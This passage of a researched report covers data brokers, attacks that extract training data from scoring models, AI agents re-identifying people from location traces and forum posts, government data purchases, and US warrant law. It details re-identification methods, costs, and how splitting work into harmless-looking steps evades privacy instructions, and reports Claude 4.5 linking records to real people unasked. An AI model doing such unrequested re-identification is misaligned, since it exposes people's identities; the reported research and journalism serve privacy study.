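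| Method | 5,000 records | 500 records | 50 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imputation without the model | 62% | 39% | 24% |
| Imputation plus the model's outputs | 60% | 42% | 33% |
| Imputation plus the model's internal values | 64% | 51% | 50% |

The attack looked for the ten *neurons*, or intermediate values in the network's calculation, that were most closely linked to ethnicity. Access to the model's internal values roughly doubled the success of attackers who had only 50 records of their own, but attackers with 5,000 records gained almost nothing from the model. When the task was to find Asian respondents in the census data, attackers with 500 records raised their success rate from 25% to 85%.

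Jayaraman and Evans attribute even this gain mostly to statistical patterns the model learned about the population, which apply equally to people who were never in the training data. In that sense the answer to their question is yes, and removing one patient's record before training would not have protected that patient. Dwork and Roth disagree with Mühlhoff about whether such an inference violates anyone's privacy.

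A broker the size of Acxiom already has more than enough records for imputation, so it has no need to attack a model. A small company or a thief has few records, but with a copy of a broker's scoring model it could get much of what the broker had learnt from millions of people.

### How far the results apply to purchased files

The public datasets resemble what brokers sell. German Credit is a table of borrowers, and the Japanese traces came from phone apps. But they are far smaller than brokers' datasets. One record among 1,000 can change a model's predictions much more than one among 100 million, so the results for tables probably overstate the risk to the average person in a large commercial model.

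Other features of brokered data could make memorisation more likely. A broker may hold one person under several advertising IDs, or buy the same record from several suppliers, and each extra copy that reaches the training data strengthens that person's trace in the model. When profiles have thousands of fields, almost everyone also has some unusual combination of values. A large, flexible model trained on such profiles might therefore memorise more than the tests on small tables suggest, though a simple formula with a few adjustable numbers can store little about any one person.

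Access is a further obstacle. Most of the attacks require a model's probabilities or internal values, and often many queries. A driver whose insurer uses a score sees only the premium. A client that buys scores from a broker gets a number for each person, but usually can't change the inputs and try again. The people best placed to attack a private scoring model are therefore its developer's staff, a business partner with direct access, or someone who has stolen it.

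The same techniques might be more useful for checking whether a developer trained on a broker's file at all, which California's registry leaves unclear. Evidence that is too weak to show whether a model trained on one document adds up over many. Banaei and colleagues calculate that, with a comparison model as good as theirs, 13 matched pairs of documents would give an 80% chance of detecting that a model's training data included the collection, at a 5% risk of a false alarm. The test would need 87 pairs if the comparison were an earlier public version of the model.

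A broker's file has far more than 87 records, but the investigator would also need comparable records that the developer never had. Records collected after the sale would differ in date, the flaw that spoiled the early tests. Records from another broker might differ in format. Similar data in the training set can also distort the result. In the OLMo experiment, training on scientific papers also made the model better at predicting similar papers that nobody had inserted. For a paper inserted once, this effect was larger than the effect of the paper's own presence in the training data. A broker could avoid most of these problems by choosing some records at random before a sale and withholding them from every buyer. An investigator could later compare the model's predictions for the sold and withheld records.

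## Can AI attach names to records sold as anonymous?

AI can attach names to many records sold as anonymous, provided the record is detailed and the person has left traces on the public web. In tests published in 2026, AI agents with web search named people from location traces, forum posts and redacted interviews, usually for less than $5 an attempt. Most of the people in these tests were easier to find than average, so the success rates don't apply to a whole population.

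*Re-identification* means linking a record without a name to the person it describes. Location brokers typically sell records under an advertising ID and call them anonymous. Removing the name protects someone only if many other people fit the remaining facts, and a few facts often fit only one person.

### How few places single out one person

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a broker's file covers a million phones in one city. A woman's phone stays overnight in a block with 400 others, and one person in 500 works in the same block as she does. An average of 0.8 other phones will match hers in both places, and there is a 45% chance that none will. If a buyer also knows that she goes to a gym that one person in 200 uses, the average falls to 0.004, and hers is almost certainly the only phone that fits. This calculation treats the places as independent, but neighbours often commute to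 the same district, so the buyer might need another fact or two.

The best-known study of this effect, *Unique in the Crowd* (de Montjoye, Hidalgo and colleagues, 2013), used the records of 1.5 million mobile phone users, which gave each person's location by the hour and the nearest antenna. Four random points from a person's records were enough to single out 95% of the users. The share varies by place, and *Re-Identification Risk versus Data Utility for Aggregated Mobility Research* puts it at nearly 75% for Shenzhen.

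Some researchers replied that people would be safe in a larger dataset. One of them, El Emam, estimated that four points would single out only 1% of people in a dataset of about 20 million. *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets* (Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye, 2021) tested El Emam's method on real phone records. From a sample of 200,000 people, the method predicted that two points would single out 30% of people in a dataset of a million, but the true share was about 70%.

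"The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets" uses a statistical model to estimate that four known locations and times per person would single out 93% of people in a dataset of 60 million. The paper proves only that the share is at least 22%, but that would still be about 13 million people.

To name the person behind a unique record, the buyer still has to find the same places listed with a name somewhere else, such as in a telephone directory or on an employer's website.

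### Putting names to phones

Journalists have identified people in location data from commercial brokers. For *Targeting the EU* (2025), part of the Databroker Files series, the German news site Netzpolitik and four partners analysed about 278 million location records from Belgium that brokers had given them as free samples. Each record carried an advertising ID, so the reporters could follow one phone and see where it was at night and during the working day. If the home was a detached house, the name on the doorbell often showed whose phone it was. Telephone directories and residents' own websites also helped.

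The reporters counted 264 devices in the European Commission's headquarters and 756 in the European Parliament. They found the home addresses of five people who worked or had worked for the EU, three of them in senior posts. Two confirmed that the data showed their home, workplace and movements. The reporters didn't say how many attempts failed, so their success rate can't be calculated. The data was also incomplete. When a digital rights campaigner gave the reporters her advertising ID, they found only one location for her, which wasn't enough to reveal where she lived.

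The reporters' method takes time for each phone. A 2007 attempt to automate it with a reverse telephone directory named about 5% of 172 drivers. In *Agentic AI-Powered Re-Identification*, Thees, Müller and Templ (2026) gave the task to AI agents. The researchers recruited 43 volunteers in Switzerland and simulated three weeks of location data around the volunteers' real homes and workplaces, with invented leisure stops. They had studied a real broker's file to make the data realistic.

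The agents first found where each phone was at night and on weekdays, then turned the coordinates into addresses. Next they looked up the home in the Swiss register of buildings. If it was a large block of flats, they could stop, because too many people lived at that address. Otherwise they searched directories, company websites and social media for someone who matched both addresses.

They named 19 of the 43 volunteers and got 18 right, or 42% of the whole group. The researchers' web searches suggested that only 25 of the volunteers were identifiable. An attempt took 17 minutes and cost $2.24 on average, so each correct name cost about $5.35, including the cost of failed attempts.

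The sample is small, and 33 of the volunteers appeared by name on a company website. Real traces may also be noisier than simulated ones, which would make exact addresses harder to find. But they contain real visits to clubs and events, which an agent could compare with public membership lists. The Brussels investigation shows that real broker data can be used to name some people, and the Swiss test shows that the work is now cheap.

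### Matching free text

Older methods of re-identification needed a shared identifier or the same structured fields in both datasets. *Revealing urban area from mobile positioning data* describes how researchers recovered badly disguised taxi IDs from New York's trip records. Paparazzi photographs often showed the same IDs, so anyone could trace a celebrity's ride. In another case, Narayanan and Shmatikov matched film ratings that Netflix had released without names to public ratings on IMDb. Their program compared titles, star ratings and dates, and gave rare films more weight. This kind of matching doesn't work on forum posts, which don't have structured fields to compare.

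Language models can also do this older kind of matching, but they gain little when there is plenty of data. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tried to identify one user among 1,000 anonymous Netflix users from a few slightly altered ratings. With eight ratings, GPT-5 and the older method were both right about 99% of the time. With two, GPT-5 found 79.2% of users, the older method 56.0% and Claude 4.5 53.3%. The older method reached 60.2% when it allowed for date errors as large as those the researchers had introduced, which is the fairer comparison.

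The larger change is that language models can match ordinary writing to a person. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) took 987 people with LinkedIn profiles and tried to find their accounts among about 89,000 users of Hacker News, a technology forum. A language model first summarised each user's posts into a profile. Another model turned the profiles into *embeddings*, lists of numbers that are close together when texts have similar meanings, and a program picked the 100 forum profiles closest to each LinkedIn profile. Language models then chose the most likely candidate, or none, and scored their confidence. The method relies mostly on what people say about their work and lives, though it can also use writing style.

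*Precision* is the share of the attacker's matches that are right, and *recall* is the share of findable people whom the attacker correctly matches. An attacker can raise precision by discarding doubtful matches, at the cost of recall:

| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Adapted Netflix method | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Embeddings alone | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| Embeddings, then language models | 54.2% | 45.1% |

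Here too, a larger pool of candidates gave only modest protection. At 90% precision, recall was 68% with 1,000 candidates and about 55% with 89,000. Revealing less gave much more protection. When Lermen and colleagues matched the film discussions of 9,781 Reddit users across forums, recall at 90% precision was 3.1% for users whose two sets of posts shared one film and 48.1% for those whose posts shared ten or more.

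The researchers also let agents search the whole web instead of a fixed list. The agents worked from edited summaries of 338 Hacker News users' posts. They correctly named 226 users (67%) and wrongly named 25, at a cost of $1 to $4 per user. All these users had linked their accounts to LinkedIn themselves, and the researchers had removed the links. People trying to stay anonymous probably reveal less about themselves.

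In the matching tests above, every user had a correct match. In practice, many forum users have no profile in the attacker's list, so any match for them is wrong. From another Reddit test, Lermen and colleagues estimated that even if only one user in 10,000 had a match, their method would find 9% of those users at 90% precision. The test was too small to establish this. It included 5,000 users without a match, and the estimate requires that the method wrongly matched none of them. Zero errors in 5,000 is still compatible with a true error rate of 0.06%. At that rate, a search of ten million users, 1,000 of whom had a match, would produce 90 correct matches and about 6,000 false ones.

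### The redacted interviews

In December 2025, Anthropic published partly redacted interviews with 1,250 professionals, including 125 scientists, about how they use AI. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, picked out the 24 scientists who mentioned published work and had an agent search for it. The agent found the publication in six cases, for less than $0.50 per interview. Some were theses, which have a single author and so identify the interviewee. Lermen and colleagues ran their own agent on interviews with 33 of the scientists and judged that it had named nine correctly and two wrongly.

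These rates of about a quarter apply to people who described their research in detail. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) searched all 1,250 interviews and verified 43 matches, or 3.4%. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026) counts 53, including some that only narrowed the interviewee down to a small group, such as a paper's co-authors. Nobody outside Anthropic has a list of the participants, so the researchers had to check matches by hand and can't tell how many they missed.

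Anthropic told Li that participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts and that the redaction was "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard".

Wen and Li used a language model to write 822 synthetic interviews from facts about real people who had introduced themselves on Reddit and linked to their own web pages, so the correct names were known. The five best agent set-ups each identified the person in 47% to 48% of the interviews. Three models identified 15% to 28% without searching the web, using only what they had learnt in training. When the researchers kept only the names a model was highly confident about, the share that were correct rose from 18–45% to 89–97% for the six strongest set-ups. An attacker could therefore run thousands of searches and check only a few results.

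None of this text came from a broker, but brokers such as Socialgist sell forum and blog posts that contain the same kind of detail.

### From a name to a profile

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Profiling for Pennies*, studied what an agent can find out once it has a name. Their system, IcebergExplorer, starts from a person's full name and main affiliation, such as a university, so it doesn't re-identify anyone. It searches the web, extracts facts from pages and photos that seem to concern the right person, and uses them to write new searches. The researchers tried it on 30 computer scientists who had given their consent:

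| Profiler | Facts per person | Correct | Time per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| IcebergExplorer with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96 | 93% | 21 minutes |
| IcebergExplorer with GPT-4o | 70 | 92% | 5 minutes |
| IcebergExplorer with GPT-4.1 | 101 | 79% | 14 minutes |
| Human experts | 15 | 100% | 18 minutes |

Chen and colleagues summarise the results as more than 90% accuracy within ten minutes for under $3. But the $3 figure is for Gemini, which took 21 minutes. GPT-4o finished within ten minutes but refused to profile 30% of the people. At 93% accuracy, a profile of 96 facts contains about seven false ones.

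A second test, on 30 volunteers from varied backgrounds, gave results similar to those for computer scientists, who have unusually full records online. The system found 68 facts per person in about six minutes, and the volunteers confirmed 92% of them. For one volunteer, it combined tagged locations and restaurant posts to work out facts that no single page contained: a weekly commute between two cities, the location of the family home and a rough level of wealth.

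The Swiss agents produced a name and often a workplace, which is all IcebergExplorer needs. A buyer of location data could run the agents and then IcebergExplorer for roughly $8 per person named, though neither group of researchers tested the combination.

### Coarser data, counts and noise

A broker can make location data coarser before selling it. De Montjoye and colleagues found that the number of people with unique records falls roughly with the tenth root of the resolution. Making the data ten times coarser would therefore reduce that number by about 21%, and halving it would require data about 1,000 times coarser.

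Coarsening location data does more to hide a home address. *YJMob100K*, the Japanese phone dataset, gives positions only as 500-metre squares and also hides the city and the dates. A buyer can't pick out one home in a square that contains hundreds. Someone who already knew the city and several places a person had been might still identify that person's trace. The data remains useful for predicting how people move around a city, but an advertiser can't use it to find out which shop someone entered.

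Adding random noise to coordinates protects a home less than it seems to, because the errors average out. If a broker shifts each position independently by about 200 metres in each direction, the average of 100 nights will be only about 20 metres off. It is safer to sell counts, such as the number of visitors to a restaurant each hour, with noise added. The epidemic model built on SafeGraph's data needed only counts of visits. But for a clinic with three visitors, even a small amount of noise can be as large as the count itself, and buyers cannot use counts to follow or target an individual, which is what many of them pay for.

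Text is harder to protect. Wen and Li tried several defences on 143 of their synthetic interviews, all of which at least one model had identified before. The table gives the average across 12 set-ups:

| Defence | Interviews identified |
|---|---|
| None | 75.1% |
| Mask names of people, places and organisations | 62.0% |
| Mask names and paraphrase the rest | 45.9% |
| Remove passages that a trained model marks as identifying | 35.1% |
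| Replace identifying details with false ones | 34.2% |
| Tell the attacking model to protect privacy | 21.6% |

Masking names leaves descriptions such as a job combined with a project and a date, and at least one set-up could still identify 85% of the interviews. Adding false details worked better, but it makes the text unreliable for research, and some models detected the contradictions and treated them as transcription errors. The privacy instruction had the largest effect, but an attacker can leave it out. Chen and colleagues found that such instructions almost never stopped IcebergExplorer, which splits the work into small, harmless-looking steps.

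### Contracts against re-identification

Data stays just as identifiable when a broker's contract forbids buyers to re-identify anyone, and the clause binds only those who sign it. It does give the broker grounds to sue, and it probably deters large companies with a reputation to protect. But some of X-Mode's customers ignored their terms, and the reporters in Brussels got their data as free samples. Some brokers also sell identity resolution, so a buyer may be able to pay to have records matched to names instead of working out the matches.

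Breaches of the clause are hard to detect. The broker can't see what a buyer does with a file, and Thees and colleagues point out that someone who runs an open model on their own computer leaves no record with an AI company. A buyer could even break the clause by accident. In one of the controlled tests by Ko and colleagues, Claude 4.5 linked records to the right person in 16 of 20 cases during an ordinary analysis task, without being asked to identify anyone.

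The companies in the Databroker Files mostly defend themselves differently, by saying that the trade is legal and that users consented, according to *All you need to know about how adtech data exposes the EU*. Neither claim bears on whether the data is anonymous. Many US state privacy laws exempt data that companies have de-identified. Under European law, the test is whether anyone is reasonably likely to identify the person, given the cost, the time and the available technology. A broker could once argue that nobody would spend hours tracing an ordinary person's phone, but that argument is much weaker when an attempt costs $2.24 and needs no human work.

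## What do governments buy, and how do they use AI on it?

Governments buy many of the same records that advertisers and insurers do, including phone locations, social media posts, property records and insurance claims. American agencies have used software to search phone locations and to link purchased records with their own files. US intelligence agencies also plan to let analysts run language models on purchased data. Critics fear that officials will use these models to pick out people by their political views, but there is no public evidence that an agency has done this.

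### The known purchases

Most of these purchases became public through journalists, campaign groups and members of Congress. Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* collects press reports on the military. *ICE awards contested, controversial surveillance contract to Thomson Reuters* (Wilkinson, 2026) describes two contracts at Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), one of them from documents that the legal group Democracy Forward got through a records request. Senator Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, wrote to the government in 2024 about purchases by the National Security Agency (NSA). Two more purchases came up in Congress in 2026.

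| Buyer | Data or service | Date | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Special Operations Command | Phone locations from consumer apps, including a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads | Reported in 2020 | Press report |
| ICE | Monitoring of up to a million people, by the defence technology company CACI | September 2020 to March 2025 | Contract |
| Defense Intelligence Agency | Phone locations, including those of phones in the US | Reported in 2021 | Press report |
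| NSA | Domestic metadata (records about communications, not their content) | Public by 2024 | Senator's letter |
| FBI | Commercial data of unstated kinds | Confirmed in March 2026 | Director's testimony |
| Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) | Phone locations | Cancelled in 2026 | Senator's press release |
| ICE | Monitoring of up to a million people, by Thomson Reuters | Awarded in September 2026 | Procurement notice |

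Several branches of the military have also reportedly bought access to a database of internet traffic that grows by more than 100 billion records a day. According to Just Security, some of those records include people's browsing history and the contents of their communications.

The FBI's testimony establishes that the bureau buys commercial data but not what kinds, which makes it less clear than the headlines about it. At a Senate hearing on 18 March 2026, Wyden asked the bureau's director, Kash Patel, to commit to not buying Americans' location data. Patel answered that the FBI "uses all tools", FedScoop (2026) reported. He added that the commercial data it buys is consistent with the Constitution and electronic privacy law. FEDagent's *FBI Resumes Buying Commercial Data Renewing Debate Over Warrantless Surveillance* reports that the FBI later pointed out that neither Patel nor the bureau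 had mentioned location data. But Wyden had asked about location data, and Patel did not give the commitment.

Staff from the offices of Senator Ron Wyden and Representative Michael Cloud told the ATF that the location data it was buying was legally dubious, citing the FTC's cases against X-Mode and Venntel. The ATF cancelled the contract six days later, according to Wyden's office (2026). The agency probably didn't rely heavily on the data if it could drop it that quickly, though it may have had another source.

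Much less is public about local police. Uren (2026) notes that local forces in the US have used this kind of data. California asks brokers on its registry whether they sold data to law enforcement, but the registry doesn't name the police forces that bought the data.

### Immigration enforcement

ICE's contract with Thomson Reuters is worth $125 million. ICE said in documents it published while looking for a supplier that it wanted to find "potentially criminal and fraudulent behavior before crime and fraud can materialize". It asked for court and property records, social media posts, international travel data, phone locations and any data the supplier already owned. *ICE's $125M Thomson Reuters deal adds data layer to identity targeting systems* (Kimery, 2026) connects the purchase with ICE's investigative systems and its biometric systems, which identify people by their faces or fingerprints.

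The earlier CACI contract cost about $106 million over four and a half years, or about $24 per person per year if the list of monitored people was always full. At that price, an agency can afford to watch people it has only slight reason to suspect. The contract required real-time data from "various" sources, including the "deep web" (pages that ordinary search engines don't index). ICE also wanted to share the results with partners abroad.

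The contract documents describe what ICE wanted the system to do, so they are weaker evidence of what it achieved. One critic told Wilkinson that researchers have found no consistent way to predict who will become a criminal. If few of the million people were planning a crime, even a fairly good model would mostly flag innocent people, for the same reason that most flags for a rare illness are wrong. When asked how it prevents misuse, the Department of Homeland Security, ICE's parent department, said it would not comment on "law enforcement sensitive methods".

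ICE has other commercial sources too. The Cato Institute's *The Federal Government Has a New Plan to Access Your Private Data* cites 404 Media reports that ICE searched a database of insurance claims and medical bills to find people to deport. It also cites reports that airlines sold passengers' flight data to Homeland Security and that Customs and Border Protection (CBP) tracked people's movements with data from online advertising. In March 2026, 71 members of Congress wrote to the department's inspector general about its purchases.

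### Why nobody knows the total

A 2021 search of public records found 30 federal contracts for brokers' data, worth about $86 million. ICE's contract with Thomson Reuters is worth more than that by itself. So was the CACI contract, which had already begun in 2021. The search may have missed the CACI contract, included only its first payments, or not counted CACI as a broker. The $86 million is therefore best treated as a minimum for that time.

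Contractors make the purchases hard to trace. Wyden says X-Mode's lawyers confirmed in 2020 that it was selling data from phones in the US to military customers through defence contractors. Ankney's *Data Mining* cites a *Wall Street Journal* investigation which reported that Near Intelligence, which claimed to have data on more than a billion devices, also supplied military and intelligence agencies through contractors. A search of federal contracts for either broker's name could miss these sales. Many contracts also combine data with software and staff, as CACI's did, so even a published price doesn't show how much the agency paid for the data.

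In January 2022, a panel of advisers finished a 90-day review for the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the 18 US intelligence agencies and offices. The panel found that the agencies were collecting more and more CAI but did not know how much, what types or what they were doing with it, according to EPIC's *ODNI Releases Partially Declassified Report on Data Purchases* (2023). Senator Ron Wyden's office also concluded that ODNI did not know which agencies were buying Americans' data.

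### The first public report on CAI

ODNI published its first report on the intelligence agencies' commercial data in September 2026. Sherman (2026), in *Where Is Federal Law Enforcement’s Data-Buying Transparency?*, describes the report as short. It gives statistics on how much sensitive data the agencies buy and includes some of their uses and spending. An intelligence policy that ODNI amended in February 2025 requires a public report every two years, according to *Intelligence-community rules for sensitive commercial data*.

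Any count of "sensitive" data depends on what agencies put in that category. Under ODNI's 2024 framework, a dataset is sensitive if it contains a "substantial" volume of Americans' identifying information, or more than a trivial volume of records that reveal someone's "pattern of life" over time. Just Security objects that the framework doesn't automatically treat even location tracking as sensitive, and that each agency decides what counts as substantial. Two agencies could buy the same file and report it differently. The published numbers are still an improvement on 2022, when ODNI had no count.

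Federal law enforcement agencies publish no comparable report. Sherman argues that Congress should require police agencies to disclose what data they buy and how they use it. The gap is large because the intelligence agencies' report leaves out much of what matters to people inside the US. The FBI's intelligence branch belongs to the intelligence community, but ICE and the ATF do not, so the report omits their contracts. Two bills from 2025 would not have closed the gap. According to Biometric Update, they applied only to the intelligence agencies and would have required annual briefings or reports to Congress on the data those agencies bought.

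### A single portal, and a breach

ODNI wants the intelligence agencies to search and buy commercial data in one place. According to Intelligence Community News, it published a request for information on 29 August 2024, an early step in which an agency asks companies what they could supply. The Intercept later obtained procurement documents for the project, called the Intelligence Community Data Consortium. The project would create a website where analysts can search data the government already has and a "data marketplace" where agencies can buy more. ODNI mainly wants to reduce waste, because agencies have unknowingly bought the same data twice and paid for licences they didn't use.

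According to the documents, the portal will include sensitive data and will eventually let users analyse it with language models. It will also offer *sentiment analysis*, software that estimates people's opinions from what they write or do. Such software can often detect whether a product review is positive, and modern language models do this well, so Calli Schroeder, a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center, went too far when she told The Intercept that sentiment analysis "cannot work". But working out someone's political loyalties from their movements or a few ambiguous posts is much harder.

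A shared portal could make purchases easier to supervise, since one set of records would show who searched for what. But the plan leaves the analyst's agency out of usernames, which would make those records less useful to an outsider. Sellers would also have some say in whether their data counts as sensitive, and they have a commercial reason to avoid a label that makes the data harder to use. Emile Ayoub of the Brennan Center, a legal think tank, fears that immigration investigators could use the portal to find student protesters. The documents allow some agencies outside intelligence and defence to use it, but don't describe such a search.

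ODNI told The Intercept that it was cutting duplicate contracts and ensuring that the agencies uphold Americans' rights. It did not answer questions about whether the portal would sell data on US citizens or how it would use AI.

Collecting data in one place also gives hackers a better target. In November 2026, the CIA and ODNI discovered a breach of a system for analysing open-source intelligence, which is drawn from public and commercial material. One source said the exposure was limited and did not involve classified information (Starks, 2026, *Unclassified intel system hit by hackers, affecting CIA, ODNI*). Another said the agencies had already resolved the disruption (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CIA, ODNI unclassified intelligence system hacked*).

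It is unclear whether the hackers saw any brokered data. Xinhua's *Unclassified materials from CIA, intelligence office exposed in cyberattack* (2026) reports, citing *The New York Times*, that open-source intelligence can include "highly revealing" data from vendors. A security adviser whom Starks quotes was more worried about the analysts' searches, from which a foreign government could learn what the CIA is interested in and what it is missing. The reports don't connect the system with the planned portal, but the portal would hold both data about Americans and a record of what analysts look up.

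### Linking records and searching for phones

Long before language models, agencies used record-linking platforms such as Palantir's Gotham. An agency loads its tables into the platform and marks which columns contain names, phone numbers or addresses. The software looks for the same value in different tables. Suppose a visa file contains a man's phone number and an old address, and a purchased customer list contains the same number with a new address. The software joins the two records, which gives the agency his probable new address. ICE has used a Palantir tool called FALCON-SA to find previously unknown connections between people and organisations in government and commercial databases.

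Phone-location search differs in that the analyst can start with a place and no suspect. The analyst draws a boundary on a map, called a *geofence*, and chooses a time period. The software lists the advertising ID of every phone recorded inside the boundary during that period. The analyst can then pick one phone and see where it was before and afterward.

Agencies have used Venntel's version of this tool, according to government records published by the ACLU, a civil-liberties group. CBP followed phones to "locations of law enforcement interest" and monitored travel patterns. In one document, Venntel described helping to trace a single device across the US and Mexico. In an email exchange, the Secret Service discussed how investigators could find phones near popular border crossings and look up where those phones had been in the preceding months. The exchange is somewhat stronger evidence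 that the tool could do this than that investigators did it.

The same search would work on a political demonstration if the boundary on the map were changed. ODNI's advisers warned that buyers could use phone or advertising records to identify everyone who attended a protest, according to Biometric Update. The public records on Venntel concern borders and travel, so for now, listing protesters is only a feared use.

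In a sales presentation, a startup called Anomaly Six demonstrated that it could track Chinese navy sailors, as well as CIA and NSA employees on their way to and from work, The Intercept reported. The trade worries the agencies that use it because the same data can expose their own employees.

### Asking a language model

A language model can work directly from reports, transcripts and posts, without tables or a shared phone number. It can match people by what they write, as in the Hacker News tests.

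Language models change the questions an analyst can ask. With older tools, an official looking for the organisers of a rally might search for a known person's contacts or for phones at a known address. With a language model, the official could ask which people in a file of posts seem likely to organise a rally. The model would assess each person's posts and return a list. Just Security's examples of such questions include who holds "unAmerican" views, who is likely to join a protest against ICE and who is likely to organise a rally against abortion.

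These examples are warnings about what the technology allows. The portal's documents are good evidence that officials intend to use language models on purchased data, but not that they intend to ask about political views. There are few technical obstacles to doing so. Agents in the Hacker News tests cost $1 to $4 per person, so a similar search for each of the million people on ICE's list would cost a few million dollars, a small part of the contract with Thomson Reuters.

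The model's answer also depends on how it interprets vague wording. "Likely to cause trouble at a protest" has no agreed meaning, and an official who receives a ranked list can't easily tell whether the model relied on threats, sarcasm or the person's choice of friends. Just Security adds that analysts may trust the list too much because they expect more blame for ignoring a correct warning than for acting on a false one. Better models will make fewer mistakes, but they won't remove that incentive, and they can't check a prediction about a protest that hasn't happened.

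### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic disagreed about whether a supplier may restrict such uses. The military had put Anthropic's language model, Claude, on classified systems in a pilot program. The contract prohibited using Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to replace these terms with permission for "any lawful use", and Anthropic refused.

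The Pentagon then moved to exclude Anthropic from defence contracts and listed it as a supply chain risk, according to Gizmodo. Anthropic has sued. In May 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight other companies to use AI on its classified networks. The companies are SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle.

The Pentagon's chief technology officer argued that the restriction was unnecessary because the law and the department's policies already forbid mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic's chief executive replied that the law lets the government buy detailed records of people's movements, browsing and associations without a warrant. He said AI could then combine these scattered facts into a picture of anyone's life "automatically and at massive scale".

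The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because the two sides define surveillance differently. The Pentagon doesn't count buying data as mass domestic surveillance. If the Pentagon is right, "any lawful use" allows the military to run a language model on purchased records about millions of Americans. Anthropic's restriction would have mattered most in that case, because the law, as the government reads it, sets no limit there.

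OpenAI says its agreement also bans mass domestic surveillance. How much the ban protects people depends on whether it covers analysing purchased data, and Just Security thinks most of the companies have accepted the Pentagon's interpretation. The episode also shows how little one supplier's refusal can achieve, since Anthropic could withhold only its own model and the Pentagon found eight other suppliers.

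### Officials' reasons for buying

The intelligence agencies' best argument is that their rivals can buy the same data. In a January 2022 report to ODNI, its advisers admitted that unlimited access to commercially available information could give the government more power than American traditions allow (ODNI, 2022). But they wrote that the agencies could not "willingly blind" themselves to this information. Losing certain datasets would put the agencies at a "significant disadvantage" compared with foreign adversaries, according to CBS News. The advisers recommended rules for buying and using the data, but did not ask the agencies to stop.

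There is some evidence that US rivals use commercial data. According to Senator Ron Wyden's office, US Central Command, which runs American military operations in the Middle East, told Congress in April 2026 that it had received several reports of adversaries using commercial location data to target or watch US personnel. This is good evidence that the data is useful to a military, but a much weaker reason for American agencies to buy data about people in the US, because buying it doesn't stop an adversary from buying the same records. Wyden and 13 other members of Congress used the reports to argue for better protection of soldiers' phones.

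Officials have said little about specific results. Patel told the Senate that purchased data had produced "some valuable intelligence" for the FBI, but he cited no cases or figures. Venntel gave a more concrete account of tracing a device across two countries, but it sells the data and did not say whether the trace led to an arrest. Investigators may have good reasons to keep successful methods secret, but they could publish how many searches they ran and how many led to a charge without naming a suspect or a source.

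### Purchases in Europe

European intelligence agencies also buy data that the advertising industry collects. The think tank interface calls this *advertising-based intelligence* and argues that its unrestricted use harms both security and fundamental rights. Its security argument resembles Central Command's warning, since foreign adversaries can get the same datasets. An agency that pays for location data also helps sustain a market where others can buy data on its own staff's movements.

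Interface recommends that the bodies overseeing these agencies regularly check the search logs and the purposes for which the agencies use purchased data. It also wants overseers to publish as much about the purchases as the law allows, and suggests they consider using AI to review contracts between the intelligence services and private companies before anyone signs them. This might help an overseer with a small staff, but only if the agency hands over the contracts, including those with the contractors that supply brokers' data.

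## May governments buy data they would need a warrant to demand?

US agencies buy phone location records without a warrant, and no court appears to have directly decided whether the Constitution lets them. In June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled that police carry out a search when they get a person's phone location records from a technology company, so they normally need a warrant. But the police in that case had demanded the records, and the ruling doesn't cover purchases. Congress has not banned such purchases.

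### What counts as a search

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people's "persons, houses, papers, and effects" against unreasonable searches. Police generally need a warrant from a judge or magistrate to search for evidence of a crime. To get one, they have to show probable cause, meaning a fair probability of finding that evidence, and describe what they want to search. If what they do isn't a search, the amendment doesn't require them to have a warrant or a reason.

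Courts used to ask mainly whether officers had physically intruded on someone's property. In *Katz v. United States* (1967), a wiretapping case, the Supreme Court extended Fourth Amendment protection to anything a person reasonably expects to keep private. It later made a large exception for records held by someone else. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), it ruled that a bank's customer could not reasonably expect his cheques and deposit slips to stay private, because he had chosen to give the bank that information and took the risk that it would tell the government. *Smith v. Maryland* (1979) applied the same reasoning to the numbers a person dials. Lawyers call this the third-party doctrine. If courts applied it strictly to smartphones, very little would be protected, since almost every app sends data to a company.

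### Carpenter v. United States (2018)

Police investigating a string of robberies used a court order to make wireless carriers hand over records of which cell towers the phone of a suspect, Timothy Carpenter, had connected to. The order required only reasonable grounds to believe the records were relevant, which is easier to show than probable cause. One carrier's records covered 127 days, with about 101 locations a day, and placed his phone near four of the robberies.

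In Carpenter v. United States, the Supreme Court ruled five to four that the government conducted a search when it obtained a man's phone location records. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that a long record of someone's movements reveals their family life, politics and religion, and lets police look back at people nobody suspected at the time. He added that people don't really choose to share these records, because a phone creates them automatically and modern life is hard without one.

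The ruling covered seven days or more of cell-tower records. It left open shorter periods, requests for every phone near a tower, and collection for national security. Justice Kennedy, dissenting, called the line between cell-tower records and bank records "unprincipled and unworkable", because police can get bank records without a warrant even though those can also show who has visited a psychiatrist or given money to a church.

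### Chatrie v. United States (2026)

In May 2019, a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, of $195,000. The police had no suspect, but the robber had seemed to be talking on a phone, so they obtained a *geofence warrant*, an order for data on every phone inside a boundary. The warrant covered a 150-metre radius around the building for one hour. Google first supplied records for 19 phones, without names. The police picked nine and received two hours of their movements, inside and outside the circle. They then asked for three of the names, one of which was Okello Chatrie's.

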